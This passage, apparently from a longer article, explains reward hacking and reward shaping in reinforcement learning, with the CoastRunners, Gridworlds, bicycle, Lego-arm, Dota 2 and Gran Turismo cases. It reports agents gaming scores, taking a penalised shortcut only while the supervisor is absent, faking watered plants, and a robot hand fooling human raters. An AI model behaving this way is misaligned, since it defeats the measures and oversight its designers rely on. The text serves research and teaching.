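| Agent57 | 23,071 | 3,120% | 28% |
| MEME | 87,793 | 11,876% | 107% |

The first agent is nearly twice as good as a human or about a sixtieth as good, depending on which human it is compared with. Across the 58 games with a registered record, the median record was about 4,400% on the usual scale, compared with about 200% for Rainbow. The best agent that Toromanoff and colleagues tested had a median of 3.1% when measured against the records, and it beat the record in four games.

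World records are a demanding standard because the specialists who set them may play for hours at a stretch, while most published agents had to stop after 5 or 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed nearly all of the time limit. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for a stricter standard, that a superhuman agent should also learn as efficiently as a person. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames per game, about 53 years of play at normal speed.

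The 20% figure for CoastRunners therefore reveals little about the agent's skill, since nobody outside OpenAI knows who the humans were. The comparison with completing the course is more useful because it does not depend on them, and it shows that even a perfect racer would have scored less than the boat in the lagoon.

### A boat race with two scores

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreates the problem on small boards, where an agent moves one cell at a time and every reward can be checked by hand. Each board has a visible reward that the agent trains on and a hidden performance measure that it never receives. The hidden measure captures what the designers want.

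The boat-race board has a ring of eight cells around a wall. Four have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point on every step and gains 3 whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow. The hidden measure is the agent's clockwise movement minus its anticlockwise movement over a 100-step attempt.

A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. The agent can also step onto an arrow and back off repeatedly. Each of these cycles takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is also half a point per step. Both behaviours produce the same sequence of rewards (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on), so their returns are equal at every discount factor. Over 100 steps, both earn 50 points, but the agent completes twelve and a half laps by circling the track and none by stepping back and forth.

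Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and a policy-gradient method called A2C, on the board for a million steps. Both learned to collect a high reward by moving back and forth between two cells. This earned only as much as racing did, unlike the loop in CoastRunners, which earned more. The agents probably learned it because a two-cell movement is easier to stumble on than a lap. A reward for progress that cancelled out whenever the boat returned to its starting point would have stopped them from earning reward this way.

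Other boards in the suite gave similar results. On one, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but its reward counts the plants that look watered. Putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered, and both algorithms learned to do this. On another, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was away.

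Leike and colleagues put these loopholes in on purpose, so the results cannot show how often such faults arise by accident. They do show that ordinary algorithms have no mechanism for avoiding a loophole once it exists. Researchers still use the boards. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the boat race with a small neural network. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models on the track and found that one fell into the two-cell loop while another completed laps.

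### Did the agent do anything wrong?

One can object that the CoastRunners agent played the game as it was scored, since nobody told it to race. A person who noticed the lagoon while trying to set a high score might well do the same, and other players would call it clever.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) consider an unexpected route to a high score a good sign in one case, when researchers are using a game to test whether a learning algorithm can achieve the objective it receives. Leike and colleagues also grant that their hidden measure can look unfair. An agent can't tell from the reward alone that stepping back and forth on one tile is a less valid way to earn reward than driving round the track, and they ask how it is supposed to know this.

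OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that its score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Anyone who read only the benchmark results would have concluded that this agent raced better than people. OpenAI's mistake was to use the score as a measure of racing without checking that it was one. The agent made no mistake in learning, and the game's makers had never promised that points measured racing.

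Krakovna and colleagues write that a weaker algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and end up closer to what the designer wanted, so careful specification matters more as algorithms improve. They describe the CoastRunners targets as a badly designed shaping reward. That fits what the game makers probably intended, which was to draw players along the course. But according to OpenAI, the agent's reward came only from the targets, so there was no reward for finishing that the targets could have helped the agent reach.

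### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI suggested three directions for research. It did not report testing any of them on CoastRunners.

The first is to learn from demonstrations. Nearly all people would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would too. The post mentions no specific weakness in this approach, but imitation alone is limited by human skill, and adding reinforcement learning means training on the faulty score again. OpenAI was already combining the two. According to a post on the developers' blog of Kongregate, a games website, Universe agents started from examples of good human play and then trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that began as a competent racer would still gain points by moving to the lagoon, if it ever found it.

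The second is human feedback, in which people rate the agent's attempts or share control with it. OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling, which is plausible because anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. Other faults are harder to see. In an experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind the following year, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the people judging it think it had grasped the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

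The third is to train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward for a new one. Most racing games are about finishing first, so the agent would give that more weight than the odd scoring of CoastRunners. OpenAI warned that an agent trained on many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes are higher. It also warned that if a neural network infers the reward, it may assign high values to strange situations that serve no sensible goal. The agent could then exploit those situations as it did the lagoon in CoastRunners.

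## The bicycle that rode in circles: rewards for partial progress

The agent in CoastRunners got nothing for finishing the race, so its score was wrong from the start. But a designer can also start with a correct reward for reaching a goal, add a sensible-looking bonus to speed up learning, and end up with an agent that goes round in circles. This happened to Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) with a simulated bicycle, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*.

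Their agent had to learn both to keep the bicycle upright and to steer it to a particular place, which was 1,000 metres away according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the agent earned a reward only on arrival, it would hardly ever receive one as a beginner. In the corridor from the first section, an agent stepping at random would take 999,000 steps on average to cross a thousand cells. The bicycle is harder because a random rider soon falls over, which ends the attempt. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) mentions a reinforcement learning approach that needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

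Randløv and Alstrøm therefore turned to reward shaping. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had proposed shaping as a way to train animals gradually, as a sculptor works clay into a statue. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. They report that the agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and that their reward function had encouraged it to (quoted in Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021, *Policy invariant explicit shaping*).

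Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away, with no discounting. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and ends the attempt. Riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle 40 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it 40 metres further away on the other, so each lap earns 40 points. After 25 laps, or a little over 3 kilometres, the circling agent also has 1,000 points, and it can keep going. A bicycle that holds a steady lean rides in a circle, which probably made this behaviour easy to find.

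### A bonus that the agent has to give back

The obvious repair is to charge the agent as much for driving away as it earns for driving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this idea. The designer chooses any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number, its potential, to each situation. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the reward function adds

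F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The theorem is that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Φ does not have to be a good measure of progress for this to hold.

The proof only needs the extra rewards added up. Take an attempt that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. With discounting, the extra rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

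Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum simplifies to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the attempt ends at sₙ, the designer sets the potential of that final situation to 0, and the first term disappears. If the attempt never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards 0, and so does the first term, as long as Φ is bounded. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀).

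This number depends on where the attempt started, not on what the agent did afterwards. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount, so the policy that was best before shaping is still best.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a different proof, which works directly on the Q-values. Every Q-value for situation s falls by Φ(s), so the highest in each situation remains the highest. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. With a discount factor of 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually ends the attempt.

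Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Suppose that Φ counts the metres of progress since the start and γ is 1. A bicycle that covers 600 metres collects 600 points, then loses them all if it falls, because the potential drops from 600 to 0. If the designer leaves out this last step, the agent keeps the 600 points and may score higher by riding recklessly. The agent also loses its progress points when it reaches the goal, which leaves it with the original reward for arriving.

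### A loop with three places

Three places, A, B and C, lie on the way to a goal. From A the agent can only go to B, and from B only to C. From C it can enter the goal, which earns 10 and ends the attempt, or go back to A. All other steps earn 0, and γ is 0.9.

A naive designer adds a bonus of 3 for going from A to B and another 3 for going from B to C. A more careful designer sets the potential Φ to 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 0 at the goal. The step from A to B then adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and the step from B to C adds 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. Going from C to either A or the goal subtracts 6, because both have a potential of 0.

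| | Original reward | With naive bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| C to the goal | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Return from A, going to the goal | 8.1 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Return from A, looping forever | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |

With the naive bonus, going to the goal returns 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 10 = 13.8. One lap of the loop returns 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. Each lap counts 0.729 times as much as the one before, so circling forever returns 5.7 / (1 − 0.729) = 21.0 and is the best policy. With the potential-based bonus, a lap returns 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. From B, where the potential is 3, this bonus lowers both returns by 3, from 9 to 6 for finishing and from 0 to −3 for looping.

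Shaping helps even though the returns don't change, because feedback comes sooner, starting with 2.7 for the first step. Behboudian and colleagues explain that, for algorithms that keep a table, a fixed Φ has the same effect as filling in the table with Φ before training, provided the agent explores according to the differences between entries.

The ideal Φ is the best return available from each situation, which is 8.1 at A, 9 at B and 10 at C. Every step along the best route then earns 0 in total and turning back from C loses 2.71, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can help. Klassen describes an experiment in which Ng and colleagues used such an estimate on a grid where each step loses 1 point and a move succeeds about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided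 by 0.8, or roughly minus the number of steps left.

### Are other bonuses unsafe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), adding it makes the best policy worse in some task. This applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the original reward or the transitions, meaning how actions lead from one situation to the next. *Inverse RL*, a set of study notes, states the assumption that the transitions can be anything.

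Other bonuses may do no harm in a particular task. With a naive bonus of 1 instead of 3, the agent in the loop still scores more by going to the goal (10.0) than by circling (7.0), and circling scores more only when the bonus exceeds about 1.6. But a designer has to work this out for each task, which is rarely possible in a physics simulator with a continuous range of situations.

Many rewards used in practice are not potential-based. The walking reward in the first section gives the robot points at every step for moving at the right speed, whereas a potential-based version gives points for getting closer to that speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds on a walking humanoid.

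Some advice is also hard to express as a potential, such as "moving right or down is usually good". An earlier method tried to learn a suitable potential from such advice during training. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method did not preserve the best policy, although its designers believed it did, and that good advice no longer sped up learning once they corrected the error. Their own method leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice to bias which actions the agent tries, gradually reducing the bias to zero.

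### The arm that flipped the brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise was enough to teach the arm to grasp a brick, or to stack one it was already holding. The same reward failed to teach it the whole task, because random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack.

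Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for the stages before a finished stack. The arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers near the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for a finished stack. With a reward for grasping but none for reaching, it learned to grasp very slowly. With both, it learned to grasp much sooner but never learned to stack. It learned the whole task only when they added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. The final policy succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

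Several versions of the reward produced the wrong behaviour. In one, the arm flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward used the height of the bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down without picking it up. In another version, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. In a third, it learned a grip that earned the reward but made stacking impossible.

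The flipped brick is a case of reward hacking caused by measuring height at a single badly chosen point. If the height had entered the reward as a potential, the arm would have lost the gain from flipping by the end of the attempt, and flipping could not have become the best policy.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to train without partial rewards. They started attempts at random points along the path of an arm that had already learned the task, much as KataGo's developers started some games with a ring attack under way. Rewarding only success was then enough for a new arm to learn the task in a million steps, which is less than an hour of practice for 16 simulated robots. This method requires someone or something that can already do at least part of the task.

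### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled a whole team with five copies of one neural network and learned by self-play.

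As in Go, the rules define who wins, but a game lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions per hero. During training, the designers raised the discount factor γ, which lengthened the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, from 60 seconds to 840. Even with the longest horizon, the 5 points for winning count as only about 0.2 at the start of a 45-minute game, and with the shortest they count as practically nothing. So the designers added rewards for things that players generally agree are good.

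| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | that hero |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | that hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | that hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | that hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | that hero |

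The designers made the reward for a kill negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and they wanted to reduce the total reward. They wrote this list once, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

The program then subtracts the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, neither gains any reward from it. The subtraction also removes the incentive to wound an enemy, let it recover and wound it again, as the StarCraft agents did with shields, because the enemy's recovery now lowers the hero's reward by about as much as the damage raised it. The reward for a Gran Turismo racing agent later made overtaking symmetric in a similar way.

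All rewards except the one for winning also shrink by 40% for every ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so without this adjustment the large rewards near the end would dominate the learning. The adjustment also gives winning more relative weight as the game goes on. After 30 minutes a barracks is worth 1.3 points, while a win is still worth 5.

A further setting, which the designers call team spirit and write as τ (tau), controls how far teammates share their rewards:

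hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the successful hero receives 7.6 and the others 0.6 each, and with τ = 1 all five receive 2. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, since the team wins or loses together, but at that setting each hero's reward depends heavily on what the other four do. They started τ at 0.3 so that heroes could first learn to fight individually, then raised it during training.

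Training ran for 180 days spread over ten months, using up to 1,536 graphics processors for learning and more than 80,000 processor cores to run the game. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, although in 3,140 of those wins the human team had abandoned the game. All these games allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out a few items, and hand-written rules decided which items the heroes bought.

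Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller Dota agent that was rewarded only for winning, without the partial rewards. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, though it needed much more practice. It played the opening less well but coordinated its fights towards the end of the game, when the result came soon enough for the agent to learn from it. Nobody ran this version at full scale, so we don't know whether it could have produced a champion.

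### Why it worked without the guarantee

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping but state that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

Several things probably made up for this. A team can destroy each tower or barracks only once, so it cannot collect that reward in a loop. It can keep collecting gold, but gold buys equipment that helps it win. In self-play, a team that kept gathering gold and never attacked would also meet opponents that did attack. The designers rated each version by its wins and losses against a fixed set of other agents rather than by the shaped reward, so they would have noticed if the reward rose while play got worse.

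Berner and colleagues suspect that the partial rewards may still have affected how OpenAI Five played. Early versions sought out large group fights instead of building up resources for later, and could not recover if they fell behind. Later versions gathered resources when they were losing, as human players do.

### What the theorem does not cover

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, so it can't correct faults in that reward. For example, if OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus for progress along the course in CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon would still have been the best way to score.

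The theorem also doesn't cover what an agent will find in limited training. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, γ is 0.99 and the agent is 100 metres away. Moving a metre closer earns 0.99 × (−99) + 100 = 1.99, standing still earns 1, and moving a metre back earns 0.01. If a wall blocks the agent and the only way round begins with a few steps back, standing still earns more at first. The detour is still the best policy, but an agent that explores too little may never discover this. The arm that held on to its brick was probably stuck in a similar way, since a finished stack earned more than a held brick but the arm had to let go first.

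A better learning algorithm can sometimes make the bonus unnecessary. Later algorithms have solved the bicycle task without any shaping, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning*.

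## Gran Turismo: a reward with eight hand-tuned parts

A racing driver has to be fast, stay on the course and treat other drivers fairly. A program can measure speed exactly, but the rules on fair racing leave a lot to human judges. Sony AI had to put all of this into one score when it trained GT Sophy, an agent that drives in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes every term of the reward and reports what happened when some were removed. Sony AI has also described earlier versions that went wrong.

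### Rewarding speed

The obvious score for speed is lap time, but a beginner that can't complete a lap never gets one. Wurman and colleagues tried the kind of reward that Knox recommends, a fixed cost for every step, and the agent did not learn to finish the track. They used course progress instead, a stand-in for lap time from Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That earlier agent, driving alone on the track, had beaten the fastest of more than 50,000 human players. The formula is

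progress = l′ − l

where l is the car's distance along the centre line before the step, in metres, and l′ is the distance after it. GT Sophy acts ten times a second, so a car at 180 km/h covers 5 metres per step and earns 5 points before weighting. The discount factor is 0.9896, which makes holding that speed worth 5 / (1 − 0.9896) = 481 points. Rewards matter up to about 96 steps ahead, or just under ten seconds. The agent is therefore maximising its progress over the next few corners, which is close to minimising lap time but not identical.

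Driving forwards and then back earns nothing overall, apart from a small effect of discounting. This prevents the kind of reward loop that agents found on the arrow tiles of the gridworld boat race. Each full lap still earns points equal to its length.

The shortest way to gain metres along the centre line is often across the grass. The game counts a car as off course when at least three of its tyres are out of bounds. GT Sophy earns no progress there, and it also pays

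off-course penalty = −(o′ − o) × v²

where o is the total time the car has spent off course, in seconds, o′ is the same total after the step, and v is its speed in km/h. A tenth of a second off course costs 1,000 points at 100 km/h and 4,000 at 200 km/h, again before weighting. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, cars pass 300 km/h and the squared speeds became unmanageably large. There the designers used v instead of v² and doubled the penalty at the first and last chicanes, which are tight S-shaped bends.

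Without this penalty, the agent cut corners at Sarthe and lapped faster, but the game would have added 28 seconds in penalties, according to Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022). At Lago Maggiore, Wurman and colleagues found that removing the term reduced the share of laps within the track limits from 98% to 90% and slowed the laps from 114.47 seconds to 115.07. On that track, the term seems mainly to help the agent learn.

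*Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that, without a penalty for hitting walls, an agent may also learn to hit them to save time. The full reward for GT Sophy has eight parts.

| Part | What the agent gains or loses | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | gains the metres it covers | driving slowly |
| Off-course penalty | loses points for time off course, more at high speed | cutting corners |
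| Wall penalty | loses points for time touching a wall, more at high speed | using walls to brake or turn |
| Tyre-slip penalty | loses points when tyres slide in a direction they do not point | losing control of the car |
| Passing bonus | gains or loses the metres it makes up on nearby cars | following without overtaking |
| Any-collision penalty | loses a fixed amount for touching a car, whoever is at fault | contact that other rules miss |
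| Rear-end penalty | loses the squared difference in velocity when it hits a car in front | ramming from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | loses a fixed amount for contact it probably caused | sideswiping and pushing |

The designers tuned the weights by hand for each track. The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at Sarthe, and the tyre-slip penalty applied everywhere except Sarthe, so no track used all eight parts.

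### Getting the agent to overtake

With progress as its only positive reward, the agent did not try to win. If the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of progress without the risk of a crash. The designers therefore added

passing bonus = sum over nearby cars of (d − d′)

where d is the distance from the agent to the other car along the centre line, positive if that car is ahead and negative if it is behind, and d′ is the same distance after the step. A car counts as nearby if it is no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, either before or after the step. Closing a gap from 12 metres to 10 earns 2 points. Going from 1 metre behind a rival to 1 metre in front also earns 2, and the agent loses them if the rival takes the place back.

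A bonus that counted only gains would have repeated the mistake with the bicycle, because the agent could have collected it again and again by letting a car past and overtaking it. Losses count equally, so this loop adds up to zero before discounting, and the agent also has a reason to defend its position. With discounting, the loop still earns something, because the formula lacks the γ that the shaping theorem requires. An agent that gains 10 metres and loses them five seconds later keeps 10 − 10 × 0.9896⁵⁰ = 4.1 points, but it would have kept all 10 by staying in front.

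Progress and passing are the only parts whose gains and losses cancel when the agent returns to an earlier state. The other six are penalties, so the agent can't earn points from them repeatedly, but it can avoid them in unwanted ways, such as staying away from other cars altogether.

Wurman and colleagues tested the passing bonus in races between two teams of four, where the teams share 39 points. Against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, agents trained with the full reward averaged 19.7 points, while agents trained without the bonus averaged 14.9.

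### Fair racing without an exact rule

In organised racing, human judges called stewards review each incident and decide whether to penalise a driver. They accept some accidental contact and consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars involved. GT Sophy received only a signal that its car had touched another one, so the designers had to guess how a steward would rule and write that into code. On the official Gran Turismo website, Peter Wurman, who led the project, says everyone underestimated how hard it would be to get sportsmanship right.

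In early tests against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, which makes the game, the agent lost points for every collision. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the agent braked near other cars and gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained another agent with a very large collision penalty. That agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove on alone.

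The designers next tried to penalise only collisions the agent caused. They did not have enough labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version left loopholes that let the agent hit an opponent without losing points. As they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting driving much too aggressive.

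The worst case came in an internal test just over a week before the first public match, in July 2021. Agents pushed opponents aside and blocked them when they tried to pass. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify a driver who raced like that. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the agents as crashing into opponents on purpose. The evidence for this is how they drove. Pushing a car aside gained ground, so when the blame rules failed to penalise it, training made it more likely.

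The designers fixed this mainly by bringing back a small penalty for any collision and adding larger ones for the clearest offences. The penalty for hitting the car in front is four times as large at a speed difference of 20 km/h as at 10 km/h. At Sarthe, where a larger any-collision penalty had made the agent very timid, the designers added the unsporting-collision penalty. It applies when the agent hits a car from behind, sideswipes one on a straight, or collides with one in a bend, unless the other car ran into the back of the agent. Collisions that the more selective rules missed were now still penalised.

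The penalty for any collision had made the agent timid in the first tests, but not this time. Sony AI credits the agent's better driving around other cars and better training opponents. The effect of such a penalty can depend on the agent's skill. An agent that can race a metre from another car without touching it loses little, while a clumsy one scores higher by staying away.

The choice of training opponents mattered just as much. Self-play alone did not work, because a human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself is not prepared for this, so it hits the human's car and gets a penalty. In Go, by contrast, an opponent's weak move never hurts the other player. The designers therefore trained GT Sophy against a mix of earlier agents and the game's own, slower computer drivers. In a comparison with five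 agents per group, agents trained only against the game's drivers caused many collisions, while agents trained against aggressive agents learned to avoid other cars and stopped being competitive.

Wurman and colleagues also measured the effect of the collision penalties by removing first the any-collision penalty and then all of them. The agents became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them far too unsporting to race. The researchers counted "questionable collisions" as a rough indication of likely penalties. They had no exact measure of sportsmanship to test the reward against; if they had, they could have used it as the reward.

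### From one match to the next

Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so the researchers ran many copies of the game instead of speeding up the simulator as robotics researchers do. Ten consoles with 20 cars each produce 4,800 hours of driving a day. GT Sophy could get round a track within hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the reference data. Gaining the last tenths of a second took at least nine more days, bringing the total to over 45,000 hours of driving. In solo time trials in July 2021, it beat three of the world's best players, by 0.2 seconds at Lago Maggiore, 1.5 at Dragon Trail Seaside and 1.8 at Sarthe.

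Races against other cars were harder. Four copies of GT Sophy raced four leading Japanese players on the same three tracks in July and again in October. The Sarthe race counted for double points.

| | GT Sophy | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| July, Seaside and Maggiore | 40 | 38 |
| July, Sarthe | 30 | 48 |
| July, total | 70 | 86 |
| October, Seaside and Maggiore | 54 | 24 |
| October, Sarthe | 50 | 28 |
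| October, total | 104 | 52 |

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the July defeat to three faults. One car spun when it switched mid-corner from a policy for driving alone to one for driving in traffic. GT Sophy also drove too slowly when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead, which had rarely happened in training. And it braked when Tomoaki Yamanaka attacked on the last lap, because its training opponents had never been fast enough to counterattack.

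The researchers addressed the last two faults by changing what the agent practised, as with KataGo and the ring attack. They added races that began with a rival at the troublesome distance, and trained stronger opponents. They had already set up practice situations for slipstream passes, in which a car gains speed in the low-drag air behind another, because the chance to make one may not come up even once in a race.

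The team also enlarged the neural network, merged the two policies into one and made small changes to the reward, so it is impossible to tell how much of the October win came from the reward. Two match days are also a small sample. GT Sophy's record on contact was no better than the humans'. In July it received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human team received one penalty. At Sarthe in October it received two penalties for contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

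### How people chose the version that raced

Even after average performance stopped improving, each new version of the policy was slightly better at some skills and worse at others. For example, one might improve at slipstream passes but get worse at the final chicane. The researchers told the paper's referees that the last policy trained was usually not the best.

They saved thousands of versions and narrowed them down in stages. An automatic filter compared lap times, collisions and time off course. They tested the remaining versions on particular skills, and a committee studied the rankings, plots and videos. The versions the committee picked then raced one another in a tournament scored like the real event. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the remaining candidates, and their impressions counted towards the decision.

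The committee could not have made this choice from the reward alone, because the collision terms were the designers' guess at what stewards would think, and someone had to check that guess against people's judgement. A single total also doesn't show what a team needs to know on race day, such as whether a policy gets through a crowded first corner. For Sarthe the committee chose two policies, one that started well and a slightly more competitive one that took over after 2,100 metres. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in first place collided with a human driver in the first chicane and dropped to last, before recovering to win.

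In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022), from the same group, train the agent to predict the future total of each reward component separately. A designer can then see which component most influences a decision. This can reveal that a penalty is too strong, but someone still has to decide how strong it should be.

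### Objections from the referees

In Nature's published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that human expertise had gone into everything, including the inputs, the many-sided reward, the training opponents and the choice of policy. The referee wrote that this fit poorly with the idea of an agent that learns only from interacting with its environment. Wurman and colleagues replied that an imprecise goal like sportsmanship made human judgement necessary, and that other systems that work closely with people will need it too.

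The reply is fair, but it means that GT Sophy is evidence of what reinforcement learning can do when a team of experts keeps correcting the score. It is much weaker evidence of what a reward function would achieve if its designers wrote it once and left it alone, as OpenAI more or less did with its list for Dota 2.

Another referee suggested that etiquette simply meant that certain collisions were forbidden. The researchers disagreed, because whether a collision is acceptable depends on context. The same referee thought three training runs per experiment were too few. The researchers raised the number to five, but said they could not do enough runs to reach the statistical confidence they wanted, because each took ten days or more.

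J. Christian Gerdes, who works on full-size automated race cars, noticed that in the July race at Seaside three GT Sophy cars had fought one another and dropped back from the leaders. An experienced driver would often follow a rival for a while and catch the pack before fighting for position. Gerdes blamed the short time horizon of the passing reward, which is consistent with the ten-second horizon of the discount factor. The researchers agreed that GT Sophy had tactics but little strategy. They also admitted that it was still penalised for attempting clearly ill-advised passes at Sarthe's final chicane, although they had doubled the off-course penalty there and switched off the passing bonus.

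The referees also questioned whether the contest was fair. GT Sophy received the exact position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind it, and reacted in about 25 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 usually quoted for athletes. But it could adjust the controls only 10 times a second, against the humans' 60, and could not change gear itself. The researchers retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and it still set superhuman lap times at Maggiore. This answers the objection for solo driving, but they did not race the delayed versions against people, where reacting quickly to someone else's braking may matter more.

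### Later versions, and one that sees through a camera

Sony put GT Sophy into Gran Turismo 7 in 2023 and changed the reward to suit its new purpose. In its exhibition races, the agent had sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which the rules allow. Wurman told Digital Trends that Polyphony Digital wanted a model of good racing style, so the team encouraged the agent to stay between the lines. The reward in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) penalises the agent when even one tyre leaves the course. It still has eight parts, but two penalties for jerky steering replace the tyre-slip and unsporting-collision terms. It also brings back a rule for judging who caused a collision, now alongside a penalty for any contact. The same researchers also used a language model to write rewards for the game.

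GT Sophy received exact information about other cars, which would be hard to obtain on a real track. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent that beat the best human lap times using only a forward camera view and measurements from the car itself. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, extended this to races with other cars. Their driving network takes as input an image of only 64 × 64 pixels and has a memory, which lets it keep track of cars that have left the picture. During training, a second network, which estimates future rewards, receives the exact positions of everything, but the agent doesn't need this network to race.

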